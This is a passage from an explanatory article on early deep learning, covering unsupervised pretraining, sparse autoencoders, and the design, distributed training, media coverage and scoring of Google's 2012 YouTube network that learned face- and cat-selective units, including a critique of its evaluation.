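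The function is so flat over most of its range that backpropagation passes hardly any of the decoder's error to the encoder. Ranzato and colleagues therefore alternated between searching for a code that reconstructed the image well while staying close to the encoder's output, and adjusting the weights of the encoder and decoder to suit that code. Learning 200 filters from 100,000 patches took less than half an hour.

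They used the method to pretrain only the first layer of a convolutional network for recognizing digits. With 600,000 extra distorted training digits, the network's error rate was 0.49% when it started from random weights and 0.39% with pretraining, according to a lecture slide titled *Unsupervised "pre-training" also helps for models that have more data and better priors*. The lower rate was a record, but the difference amounts to ten test digits. The following year, in *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun (2007) trained several sparse layers in sequence, each learning to reconstruct its input from a sparse code.

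### Sparsity and angle detectors

The clearest early evidence that sparsity affects a second layer comes from the 2007 Stanford network described in the previous section. Lee and colleagues trained a sparse RBM with 400 hidden units on 14-by-14-pixel patches of natural images, froze it, and trained a second sparse RBM on its activations. Most of the second layer's weights were close to zero, so each unit drew mainly on a few edge detectors. Some units combined edges that lined up in a contour, and others combined edges that met at a corner.

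The team compared these units with cells in V2, the area of the visual cortex that receives signals from the primary visual cortex. The neurophysiologists Ito and Komatsu had shown macaques pairs of lines meeting at various angles and recorded which angles each V2 cell responded to most strongly. Lee and colleagues presented the same angles to their network. They first slid the shapes across the patch to find the position where each unit responded most, and excluded units that responded best to smooth random patterns.

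In the sparse network, 17% of the second-layer units responded most to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 2% in a network of ordinary RBMs and 22% in the macaque recordings. Ordinary RBMs usually learn diffuse patterns instead of edges, but a lack of edges to combine doesn't fully explain the difference, because even when an ordinary RBM did learn edges, the layer above it encoded few corners.

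The comparison doesn't show which layer's sparsity mattered, because one network had the penalty in both layers and the other had it in neither. It is also weak evidence about how the brain learns. Lee and colleagues wrote that the match "by no means indicates that the cortex is a sparse RBM". They thought it more likely that contours, corners and junctions are basic to natural images, so quite different learning systems would learn them.

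### Why pretraining was expected to help

Labels carry little information. Naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so the 60,000 labels in the standard digit set contain at most about 200,000 bits, while the Toronto network had about 1.7 million weights. An image contains far more information than its label, so Hinton and colleagues argued that a network that has to model the images can learn many more weights without overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training set that do not recur in new data).

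The shortage is worse when each class has only a few examples. LeCun reported that a convolutional network trained only on labelled images got 20% right on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories, with 30 training images per category. A network from the same group that was pretrained layer by layer reached 54% with the same number of labelled images. The two networks may have differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled test of pretraining.

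Depth makes a network harder to train because the lower layers must learn to supply what the upper layers need while the upper layers learn to use it, and both start out random. An unsupervised objective gives each layer something to learn before the others are ready. *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2009) describes this as giving each intermediate layer "hints" about what kind of representation to learn.

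If pretraining helps optimisation, the network should reach a lower error on its training data. If pretraining acts as a regulariser, restricting the network so that it overfits less, the error on new data should fall, but the training error may stay the same or rise.

### Testing the two explanations

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on handwritten digits, some from random weights and some after pretraining with RBMs or denoising autoencoders. They repeated their main comparison with up to 400 random starts, whereas earlier studies had used one or a handful.

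With pretraining, the test error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers increased from one to four, then rose at five. Without pretraining, the error rose beyond two layers, the results varied more from one initialization to the next, and the team could not train five-layer networks effectively.

The team first checked a simpler explanation. Pretraining makes the weights larger, and perhaps larger starting weights are all a network needs. They pretrained a network, recorded how its weights were distributed in each layer, and drew new random weights from that distribution. This kept the sizes of the weights but destroyed the patterns they formed. The average test errors, in per cent, were:

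| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 1.81 | 1.77 |
| Random, with pretrained sizes | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| Pretrained | 1.41 | 1.37 |

Size accounts for little or none of the gain, so the patterns must matter.

Several results then supported the regularisation explanation. When Erhan and colleagues compared networks with the same training error, the pretrained ones had lower test error. They also varied the layer size from 25 to 800 units. Pretraining helped networks with large layers and harmed those with small ones, as expected if it restricts a network, because small layers are already a restriction. Ordinary regularisers, which penalise large weights, helped far less.

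A 2007 experiment by Bengio's group had suggested that pretraining helps a network fit its training data. The group cut the top hidden layer to 20 units, so that it could not simply memorise the training set, and found that pretraining lowered both the training error and the test error. But they had stopped training early, which is itself a form of regularisation. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without stopping early, the pretrained networks had a higher training error and a lower test error than those without pretraining.

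The last experiments suggest that preventing overfitting does not fully explain the benefit of pretraining. The team used a program that distorts digits to make a practically endless supply of new ones. They trained one network from random weights on 10 million labelled examples. They pretrained another on 2.5 million unlabelled examples, then trained it on 7.5 million labelled ones. With so much data there was little overfitting to prevent, and the best strength for the ordinary weight penalties was zero. Yet the advantage of pretraining did not shrink, and the pretrained network also made fewer errors on the examples it had trained on, which looks like better optimisation.

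Erhan and colleagues tried to reconcile the results by looking at where training starts. While the weights are small, sigmoid units stay in the nearly straight part of their curve, and training can still easily change direction. As the weights grow, training settles into one region of parameter space and rarely leaves it. Pretraining would then determine the region, and more labelled data would not move the network out of it. To test this, they replaced one million of the 10 million examples at a time and measured how much the trained network's outputs changed. Early examples had more influence than later ones, except for the most recent, and the outputs of pretrained networks varied less. Pictures of the inputs that most activated the units also fit this explanation, because they showed that 7.5 million labelled updates barely changed the pretrained first layer.

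The evidence for regularisation on ordinary-sized datasets is fairly strong because it comes from several independent tests. The explanation of the endless-data result is more tentative, since each of those networks was trained from only one random start. All the experiments used small images of digits or simple shapes. The study did not test networks with a sparsity penalty, but RBMs and denoising autoencoders behaved alike, so sparse autoencoders plausibly would too. The gain from pretraining was measured against the supervised training of the time, which soon improved.

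### Self-taught learning

If pretraining works by learning what images in general are like, the unlabelled images don't have to show the objects in the task. Rajat Raina, Honglak Lee, Ng and others tested this idea, which they called self-taught learning, at Stanford in 2007. For example, a program might learn features from landscapes and use them to tell elephants from chairs. The unlabelled data may differ from the labelled data in both classes and overall statistics. Raina's team learned a single layer of features with sparse coding, then trained a classifier on those features with a small labelled set.

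*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) extended the idea to two layers. The network was a stack of convolutional RBMs with pooling units. Each pooling unit responded if any detector in a small block of neighbours was on, so shifting the image slightly had little effect on the pooling units. Sharing weights across positions made the computation more than ten times faster and allowed images of about 200 by 200 pixels. The first layer learned edges, and the second learned contours, corners and surface boundaries. Without the sparsity term, the network failed to learn oriented edges.

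They trained this network on natural scenes, with no images from Caltech-101, and then used its activations as fixed features for classifying Caltech-101 images, without the fine-tuning of step 5. With 15 labelled images per category, a classifier got 53.2% right using the first layer and 57.7% using both, compared with 46.6% for Raina's single layer. With 30 images per category, the two-layer features reached 65.4%. The best single types of hand-designed feature scored about the same, between 64.6% and 66.2%, though systems that combined many of them did better.

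### The gap that remained in 2011

Lee, Grosse and colleagues also came closer than anyone before them to learning units that respond to whole objects. They kept the first layer they had trained on natural scenes and trained two more layers on up to 100 photographs from one Caltech-101 category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. The second layer learned parts of the object, and the third combined them into larger pieces.

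To measure how specific the units were, the team tested how well each unit's activation picked out the class its network was trained on from images of faces, motorbikes and cars. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every image of the class activates the unit more than any image of another class does. For the network trained on faces, the average score rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. For cars it rose from 0.43 to 0.87. The test was fairly easy, because almost any part of a face distinguishes it from a car or a motorbike.

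The 2012 team's objection about aligned images of a single class is not quite fair to the 2009 paper, which does not describe its images as aligned and says that the training data did not specify where the object was. The paper also reports training a network on an unlabelled mixture of faces, cars, aeroplanes and motorbikes, and the network's third layer still became more specific to particular classes. But people had chosen each photograph because it showed one of those four objects. About a quarter of the images in such a mixture contain a face, and the network has little to learn besides the four objects.

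When the images were not sorted by object, the network learned only simple features. *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (2011), an updated account of the same work, reported that natural scenes still yielded only edges in the first layer and contours, corners and surface boundaries in the second. Nobody had yet obtained a unit selective for faces from a large collection of unsorted images.

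## Building the 2012 network

Le and colleagues suspected that earlier networks had failed to learn complex features partly because slow training led researchers to work at a small scale. To finish in a practical amount of time, researchers cut down their datasets and networks and typically used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The team therefore increased the data, the network size and the computing power together.

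### The data

The team took one frame from each of 10 million randomly chosen YouTube videos, which avoided near-duplicates. Each frame was a 200-by-200-pixel colour image containing 120,000 numbers, about 39 times as many as a 32-by-32 colour image. As in Ng's recipe, the team whitened the images before training.

Nobody selected or sorted the frames by what they showed. To estimate how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf face detector on 100,000 patches of 60 by 60 pixels, sampled at random from the frames. It detected a face in fewer than 3% of the patches. The share of whole frames containing a face was probably higher, because most patches of such a frame miss the face.

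### Three identical stages

The network has nine layers, divided into three stages of three layers each. The stages have the same design, and the output of each stage is the input to the next.

| Layer | Input to each unit | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | An 18×18 patch of every input channel | A weighted sum | Learned |
| Pooling | A 5×5 block of filtering units in one map | Square root of the sum of squares | Fixed and equal |
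| Contrast normalisation | A 5×5 neighbourhood in every map | Activation relative to the neighbours | Fixed |

A map is a grid of units that together cover the whole image. Le and colleagues specify eight maps per stage in the slides for their conference talk. The first stage receives three colour channels, so each of its filtering units has 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 weights. The later stages receive eight channels, one from each map below, so each of their filtering units has 2,592 weights. Filtering units apply no sigmoid, so their activations can be negative or very large.

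As in Lee and Grosse's 2009 network, pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image. *Tera-scale deep learning* (Le, 2012), a longer talk on the same work, gives the example of two filtering units that detect the same edge at two places. When the edge is at the first place, their activations are 1 and 0, and the pooled activation is √(1² + 0²) = 1. If the edge moves to the second place, the activations become 0 and 1, and the pooled activation is still 1. Squaring also removes the sign, so a pooling unit responds equally to light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges.

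Contrast normalisation then compares each pooled activation h with those around it, in two steps:

g = h − Σ G h

y = g / max(c, √(Σ G g²))

The sums run over the neighbourhood in all eight maps, and G gives nearby units more weight. The constant c, which the team set to 0.01, prevents division by a number close to zero where the image is blank. Suppose a pooled activation is 6, the local average is 4, and the typical size of g in the neighbourhood is 4. Then g is 2 and the output y is 0.5. Doubling the contrast of the image doubles all of these values except y. A unit's output is high only if the unit is much more active than its surroundings, and it is negative if the unit is less active than they are.

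The paper also does not give the distance between neighbouring patches, which is needed to redraw the network. A step of one pixel fits the network's reported size well. If every patch and block lies entirely inside its input, the filtering layers then have 183 × 183, 158 × 158 and 133 × 133 positions, with eight units at each. Their encoder weights total about 1.14 billion, compared with the 1.15 billion parameters given in the slides. On the same assumptions, a unit at the top of the network depends on a square roughly 80 pixels wide, less than half the width of the frame.

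### Separate weights for every position

The network is that large almost entirely because Le and colleagues gave each filtering unit its own weights. If the units in each map had shared their weights, as in a convolutional network, the whole network would have needed only 24 sets of encoder weights, or about 49,000 numbers. Le and colleagues note that other large networks of the time had around 10 million parameters, but this comparison is a poor guide to how many different features each network could learn, because many of the billion weights probably went into learning similar detectors again at different positions.

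The network uses separate weights for the sake of its pooling layer. If the 25 filtering units in a block shared their weights, they would detect the same pattern at 25 slightly different positions, and pooling them would only give tolerance to small shifts. With separate weights, the units can also learn versions of a pattern that differ in angle or size, so the pooled activation can stay steady when the pattern turns or grows.

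Le, Ngiam and colleagues (2010), in *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, had tested a compromise in which only units k steps apart share weights. With k = 1, this is an ordinary convolutional network. On NORB, which contains photographs of objects from many angles and under different lighting, their best fine-tuned network had k = 2 and classified 96.1% of the test images correctly. Published convolutional networks had reached 94.1% and 94.4%. Without fine-tuning, however, they selected an ordinary convolutional network with 48 maps, which scored 94.5%. These results support letting neighbouring units have different weights, but they are weak evidence for abandoning weight sharing altogether, as the 2012 network did.

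### The objective

Le and colleagues describe the network as a sparse autoencoder, but they did not use the KL sparsity target. That formula needs an average activation between 0 and 1, and a filtering unit's average can fall anywhere. Each stage has this objective instead:

J = Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

Here x is the stage's input, which is a video frame for the first stage and the output of the stage below for the others. W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder weights, so W₁ᵀx is the vector of filtering activations and the first term is the squared reconstruction error.

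The second term is the sparsity penalty. For each pooling unit j, it squares the filtering activations, sums the squares in that unit's pool using the fixed weights Hⱼ, and takes the square root. Apart from the small constant ε, this square root is the unit's activation, so the penalty is the total activation of the pooling layer. The constant keeps the slope of the square root finite when every activation in a pool is zero. With λ = 0.1, reducing the total pooled activation by 10 offsets an increase of 1 in the squared error.

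This penalty is smaller when the active units share a pool. Suppose two filtering units have activations of 3 and 4 and all others are zero. If the two share a pool, the penalty before multiplying by λ is √(9 + 16) = 5. If they belong to different pools, it is √9 + √16 = 7. This difference requires both the squares and the square root. A plain sum of squares would be 25 in both cases, and an ordinary L1 penalty, which sums absolute values, would be 7 in both.

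Training cannot move a unit to another pool, but it can change what the unit detects. For example, four filters, A, B, C and D, might be divided between two pools of two. One image activates only A and B, at 3 and 4, and another activates only C and D, also at 3 and 4. If A and B share one pool and C and D share the other, the penalty for the two images is 5 + 5 = 10. If A is pooled with C and B with D, it is 7 + 7 = 14. Training therefore favours weights that put filters that are often active together in the same pool. Two edge detectors with slightly different angles are a likely pair, since the same contour activates both, and pooling them gives the tolerance to rotation that the team wanted.

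In the example, each filter belongs to one pool, but the network's pools overlap. A filtering unit therefore has neighbours in several pools, and related filters tend to spread smoothly across a map instead of forming separate groups.

### Where the objective came from

The method's full name is reconstruction topographic independent component analysis. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding filters whose outputs are statistically independent, but in practice the outputs usually remain partly dependent. In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (2001), Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki proposed using the remaining dependence to arrange the filters on a map, which is why the name includes "topographic".

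Ordinary ICA also has to stop the filters from shrinking to zero or all becoming the same, which it does by requiring their weight vectors to have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so the rule excludes overcomplete layers.

In *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* (2011), Le, Karpenko and colleagues replaced the rule with a reconstruction error. Filters that are all zero or all alike cannot reconstruct varied images, so the error penalises them. The team proved that, for whitened data, this error is equivalent to penalising filters for departing from perpendicular and unit length. In a test on small patches, training a layer with six times as many filters as input dimensions took about an hour, while an earlier overcomplete method took two days.

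The new version also worked on approximately whitened data, which mattered for large images. Exactly whitening 200-by-200-pixel images requires analysing a 40,000-by-40,000 table of correlations, even in greyscale. Le, Karpenko and colleagues also showed that their objective matches that of a sparse autoencoder with linear units, no biases and a smooth L1 penalty. The 2012 network can therefore reasonably be called a sparse autoencoder, although its penalty applies to pools of units rather than to individual units.

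### Changes to the training procedure

In the 2011 method, the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Le and colleagues gave the 2012 network's encoder and decoder separate weights, as in Ng's recipe, because this made the work easier to divide among machines and produced better features.

Using separate encoder and decoder weights leaves a loophole in the objective as printed. Halving every encoder weight and doubling every decoder weight leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty roughly in half, and nothing in the formula prevents repeating this. Le and colleagues do not discuss the problem. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes a close copy of the network that went back to shared encoder and decoder weights, with the stated aim of saving memory, and fixed the length of each filter at 1. Together, these changes close the loophole.

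Le and colleagues also abandoned greedy layer-wise training. They added the objectives of the three stages together and trained all the weights at once. First-stage filters could then change to reduce error in the second or third stage. This risked letting the lower stages make the upper stages' task easier by producing less informative output. The first stage's own reconstruction error limited this risk because its filters still had to preserve the frame.

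Joint training was probably not essential to the result. Coates and colleagues trained their copy one stage at a time. When they tried adjusting all the stages together, the objective fell further but the features were no better.

The pooling weights were equal and stayed fixed during training, so the network did not learn which units to pool. Coates and colleagues likewise set every weight in a 5×5 block to 1, which makes a pooled activation the square root of the sum of the squared inputs.

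### Dividing the network among machines

At four bytes each, 1.15 billion weights take up 4.6 gigabytes, and training also needs memory for activations and gradients. Graphics processors (GPUs), which many groups used to speed up training, typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) explain in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* that GPUs gave little advantage when a model did not fit in that memory. Google instead used ordinary processors in its data centres, coordinated by a software framework called DistBelief.

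DistBelief split one copy of the network among 169 machines, each with 16 processor cores. It divided the units by their position in the image, so one machine held the weights for units at the left edge, another held those for units further right, and so on. Because a filtering unit connects only to a small patch, most units could get their inputs from their own machine. The machines only had to exchange activations near the boundaries.

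Dean and colleagues measured how much this local wiring helped. An image network of similar design, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. A speech network with 42 million parameters, in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, trained fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one. Using more than eight slowed training, because the extra communication took more time than the added machines saved in computation. The speech network was also much smaller, so wiring accounts for only part of the difference in speedup.

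### Five copies and asynchronous updates

Even when spread over 169 machines, one copy would have needed a long time to process 10 million frames. The team therefore divided the frames into five portions and ran a copy of the network on each. The copies shared a single set of weights, which they kept on parameter servers, in 256 partitions of about 4.5 million weights each. In the simplest version, each copy repeats the following cycle:

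1. Fetch the current weights from the parameter servers.
2. Process a minibatch of 100 frames and compute the gradient.
3. Send the gradient to the servers, which update the weights.

The updates are asynchronous, so no copy waits for the others. A slow machine delays only its own copy, whereas in a synchronised system it would delay all five. To reduce traffic, a copy can also fetch weights and send gradients only every few steps.

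The drawback is that gradients are often slightly out of date. Suppose two copies of the model fetch a weight of 1.00. The first finishes, and the server lowers the weight to 0.98. The server then applies the second copy's gradient to 0.98, although the copy computed that gradient using 1.00. The billion weights are split across servers that also run independently, so a copy may even receive a mixture of newer and older values.

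Dean and colleagues acknowledge that there was little theory to show that this was safe for deep networks, but found that it worked remarkably well. Two precautions helped in their experiments. They started training with a single copy before adding the rest, and they used Adagrad, a method that gives every weight its own step size:

step size = γ / √(sum of the weight's past squared gradients)

A weight with large past gradients therefore changes in smaller steps. With γ = 1, past gradients of 3 and 4 give a step size of 0.2, and past gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 give a step size of 2. Dean and colleagues conjectured that the smaller steps steadied weights that asynchronous updates would otherwise have made unstable.

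The five copies of the model, each on 169 machines, used 845 of the cluster's 1,000 machines. The parameter servers presumably ran on some of the rest, with several partitions per machine. Le and colleagues report three days of training on 16,000 cores, or about 1.15 million core-hours. The conference slides instead list one week, and in the longer talk Le says it took one week on 2,000 machines, also with 16,000 cores. These accounts may describe different training runs.

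Few laboratories could have afforded either, but such a cluster soon became unnecessary. In 2013 Coates and colleagues trained their copy of the network in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each, linked by a much faster network connection. According to *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blogger's review, DistBelief's speed had long been surpassed, but the idea of the parameter server was still in use.

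### From Google X to the cat headlines

The project started in Google X, the company's laboratory for ambitious long-term projects such as self-driving cars. *Brain*, X's own history of the project, dates the start to 2011. Ng and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, led the group, and Quoc Le led the experiments. Markoff (2012) reported in June, in the New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, that the work had already moved to the division that ran Google's search business, but X dates the move to late 2012.

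The paper is mainly about faces. Its opening question and most detailed experiments concern a face detector. One short section covers both cats and human bodies, and the cat unit was less accurate than the face and body units.

Google helped to shift the emphasis from faces to cats. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (2012), a post on the company's blog, Dean and Ng compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week. They reported "to our amusement" that one unit had learned to respond strongly to cats, and did not mention faces. Markoff's article, published the day before, mentioned faces in passing, and its headline misreported 16,000 processor cores as 16,000 computers. *Google team* (Owano, 2012), an article on the science news site Phys.org, reported that computers had taught themselves to recognise cats. Below it was a copy of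 the paper's abstract, which described face detectors.

Some retellings changed the experiment as well as the emphasis. X states that the team fed the network thumbnails of cats. If they had, the result would have been far less surprising, because people would have sorted the images by object, as they had for the 2009 network.

Ng was more cautious than the headline writers. He told Markoff that comparing the network's parameters to synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy", and that he had a gut feeling the field did not yet have quite the right algorithm. The training objective contained only reconstruction error and pooled activation, so the network was not trained to look for cats, although Markoff wrote that Google's "brain" had looked for them in the videos. After training, the team showed the network labelled pictures of cats and checked which units responded.

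## Finding and scoring a unit selective for faces or cats

To find a face unit in the trained network, Le and colleagues scored every unit on labelled images and reported the best one.

### The scoring procedure

The face test used 37,000 images. Of these, 13,026 came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs of faces, and the other 23,974 were distractors drawn at random from ImageNet. The team resized the images to fit the area that a unit at the top of the network can see. The scoring then went as follows:

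1. Run all the images through the network and record every unit's activation on each one.
2. For each unit, find the lowest and highest activation and place 20 equally spaced thresholds between them.
3. At each threshold, count every image with a higher activation as a face and work out the percentage of images classified correctly.
4. Take the best of the 20 percentages as the unit's score.
5. Report the unit with the highest score.

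For example, if a unit's activations range from −2.1 to 2.1, the thresholds are −1.9, −1.7 and so on up to 1.9. If the threshold 0.1 gives the most correct answers, the unit's score is its accuracy at 0.1. A unit's true best accuracy may be slightly higher than its score because the thresholds are widely spaced, and one image with an unusually high activation would space them even further apart.

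The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no" to every image would score 64.8%, because 23,974 of the images were distractors.

Le and colleagues then repeated the search for cats and human bodies, both common on YouTube. The cat test had 10,000 cat faces from an earlier study of cat detection and 18,409 ImageNet distractors. The body test had 13,026 pictures of people and 23,974 of backgrounds, both from a pedestrian-detection benchmark. The team kept the face test's proportion of positive images, so always answering "no" again scores 64.8%. The best units scored 74.8% for cats and 76.7% for bodies.

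### The baselines

The team applied the same search to several simpler systems. The table gives the score of the best unit, or its equivalent, in each.

| System | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Same network, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| First-layer units | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| 100,000 image patches as filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
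| K-means | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Deep autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Deep autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Network without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The image patches are the most instructive of the simple baselines, because they involve no learning at all. The team cut 100,000 random patches from the training frames and used each one as a template. A template's "activation" on a test image was the cosine similarity between the two, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places:

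cos(p, x) = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ / (‖p‖ ‖x‖)

The best template reached 74.0% for faces, more than halfway from the 64.8% for always answering "no" to the full network's 81.7%. Some of the templates were probably faces, because the team's face detector had found faces in just under 3% of a similar sample. At that rate, up to 3,000 templates would be faces. For cats and bodies, which vary more in pose or outline, the best template gained only about 3 points over always answering "no".

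K-means sorts examples into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. Here it produced 30,000 averages, which again served as templates, from images shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels to save computation. The deep autoencoders had sigmoid units, each connected to a small patch of the layer below. Le and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods and gave them the same 1,000 machines for three days, so greater computing power does not explain the full network's better results. Adding layers did not help by itself, since the six-layer autoencoder did worse than the three-layer one on faces and bodies.

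Contrast normalisation accounts for 3 to 5 points. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) did not train a version without the sparsity penalty, or one without pooling, so the scores don't show how much either contributed. In the paper's *Appendix*, they varied the filter width from 12 to 20 pixels and the number of maps from six to ten, and the face score changed only slightly.

The paper reports a few results inconsistently, though the differences don't affect the ranking. One table gives 76.8% for bodies and 74.6% for cats, while another table and the text give 76.7% and 74.8%. The larger of these differences amounts to 57 cat images. The best image patch for cats scores 67.2% in the text and 67.8% in the table.

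### From accuracy to errors

The cat unit is 74.8% accurate on 28,409 images, which means about 7,160 errors. Always answering "no" makes 10,000 errors, one for every cat, so the unit makes a little over a quarter fewer. The best image patch makes about 9,150. On 37,000 images, the face unit makes about 6,770 errors, compared with 13,026 for always answering "no", a reduction of nearly half.

Accuracy also does not distinguish missed cats from false alarms. All three of these outcomes would give the cat unit the same score:

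| Cats caught | Cats missed | Distractors taken for cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,840 (28%) | 7,160 | 0 | 74.8% |
| 6,000 (60%) | 4,000 | 3,160 | 74.8% |
| 10,000 (100%) | 0 | 7,160 | 74.8% |

In the first case, the unit responds only to cats but does not respond to most of them. In the last case, it responds to every cat and to 39% of everything else. By the same calculation, the face unit could respond to anywhere from 48% to 100% of the faces.

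The paper does not say how the errors split between misses and false alarms, but it includes histograms of the activations. For the face unit, faces tended to give values above 0 and distractors values below 0, with some overlap. Zero is a natural dividing line because, after contrast normalisation, a unit has a positive value only if it is more active than its surroundings. The overlap suggests that the face unit made both kinds of error. Because there were nearly two distractors for every positive image, the most accurate threshold also tends to be high, which favours misses over false alarms.

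The proportion of positive images also matters. More than a third of the test images showed a cat, a much larger share than in most collections of pictures. Suppose the cat unit responds to 60% of cat images and 17% of other images, as in the middle row. Among 10,000 images that include 100 cats, it would find 60 of the cats and raise about 1,700 false alarms. According to a caption in Dean and Ng's blog post, the unit had "learned to detect cats". It carried information about cats that no simple filter had, but it would have made a poor cat detector.

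### Pictures of what excites a unit

To find out what the face unit responded to, the team first printed the 48 test images that activated it most. These images can reveal a gross mistake, such as taking a unit that responds to round objects in general for a face detector. But they are only about one in 770 of the test images, so all 48 could be faces even if the unit missed half the faces in the test set.

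The second method used no test images. Le and colleagues searched for the input x that gives the unit its highest activation f(x), with the squares of the pixel values adding up to 1:

x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

(The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but its text clearly describes maximising.) Ng's formula for this problem works only for a single layer, so the team had to search step by step. Backpropagation can calculate how to change each pixel, instead of each weight, to raise the activation. The program changes the pixels slightly in that direction, rescales the picture to satisfy the limit, and repeats until the activation stops rising.

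The search produced a blurred but recognisable face for the face unit, and a cat's face and a human figure for the other two units. The pictures came from the network's weights alone, so they don't depend on how the team assembled its test sets. However, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change to the picture increases the unit's activation, although a quite different picture might. A unit may also respond strongly to something its one picture doesn't show.

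### Shifted, scaled and rotated faces

A unit that responds to faces of different sizes and from different angles is much more interesting than a template for one particular face in one position. To test for this, the team moved and resized ten face images and plotted the unit's average response. For rotation, they used ten sequences from the Sheffield Face Database, each showing one person's head turning. According to the conference slides by Le and colleagues, the shifts went up to 20 pixels horizontally and vertically, the sizes ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and the rotation went up to 90 degrees, a full profile.

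Le and colleagues concluded that the unit was robust to all of these changes. They emphasized the results for scaling and for the turning head most. That seems right, because the pooling layers are designed to give the network some tolerance to small shifts, but nothing in the design makes a profile resemble a frontal view. The rotated faces were also in black and white, so the unit cannot have relied on skin colour to respond to them.

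However, the tests used only ten faces, and an average over so few can stay high even if the response to two or three of them collapses. The team did not report how many of the altered faces stayed above the threshold that had separated faces from distractors, or how the unit responded to distractors altered in the same way. Without these results, the tests do not show how well the unit still separated faces from distractors after the changes. The team reported these tests only for the face unit, so there is no comparable evidence that the cat unit tolerates changes of size or angle.

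### Choosing and scoring on the same images

Le and colleagues describe their 37,000 images as a hold-out test set. The network had not trained on them, but the team used the same images to choose the best unit and its threshold and to measure its accuracy. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for scientists, calls this kind of reuse circular analysis, or "double dipping". In one of its examples, researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the neurons with low initial activity have become more active. Some of those neurons just happened to be less active than usual when the researchers sorted them. In the same way, the best score among many units probably reflects both real selectivity and chance.

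The amount of luck can be estimated. On the layer sizes worked out in the previous section, the top layer has about 125 × 125 × 8 = 125,000 units. With 20 thresholds each, the search had about 2.5 million candidates to choose from. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.817 measured on 37,000 images is

√(0.817 × 0.183 / 37,000) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. Among 2.5 million independent candidates, the luckiest would exceed its true accuracy by about five standard errors, or one point. The real candidates are far from independent, because neighbouring units and neighbouring thresholds give similar answers, so the true figure is probably smaller. Double dipping could therefore turn 81% into 82%, but it could not turn 65% into 82%.

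The baselines support this estimate. The network with random weights has as many units as the trained one and was searched the same way, so its 67.0% includes any gain from the search. The 100,000 image patches also gave the search nearly as many candidates as the top layer did. The team could have settled the question by choosing the unit on half of the images and scoring it on the other half.

Labels also contributed something to the face detector, because they were used to choose the unit. But picking one candidate out of 2.5 million takes only about 21 bits of information (2²¹ is about 2.1 million), roughly as much as the labels of six or seven handwritten digits contain. Nearly everything the unit encodes about faces must have come from the unlabelled frames or the design of the network.

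Baek, Song and colleagues later found face-selective units in untrained copies of AlexNet, the network design that won the 2012 ImageNet contest (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021). They drew the weights at random 100 times and compared the units' responses to faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces. At their significance level, chance alone would produce at most about 43.

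Baek and colleagues also avoided double dipping. They found the units with one set of images and tested them on four others, one of which consisted of computer-generated faces. In all four, the units responded more strongly to faces than to objects. They did not respond more to scrambled faces than to objects, so they were not just detecting eyes or mouths.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the weak result for random weights in 2012, because the two studies measured different things and used different networks and images. A unit can have a reliably higher average response to faces than to objects, while its activations for the two overlap so much that no threshold separates them well. The relevant evidence of learning from 2012 is the gap of nearly 15 points between the trained network and the same network with random weights, not the existence of face-selective units in itself.

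### Faces and distractors from different collections

Every face in the test came from one collection and every distractor from another, and the same was true of the cats. Photograph collections differ in more than their subjects, for example in framing, cropping and compression. A unit that responded to one of these differences would score well without responding to faces. Adding more images from the same collections would not help, because the new images would differ in the same ways.

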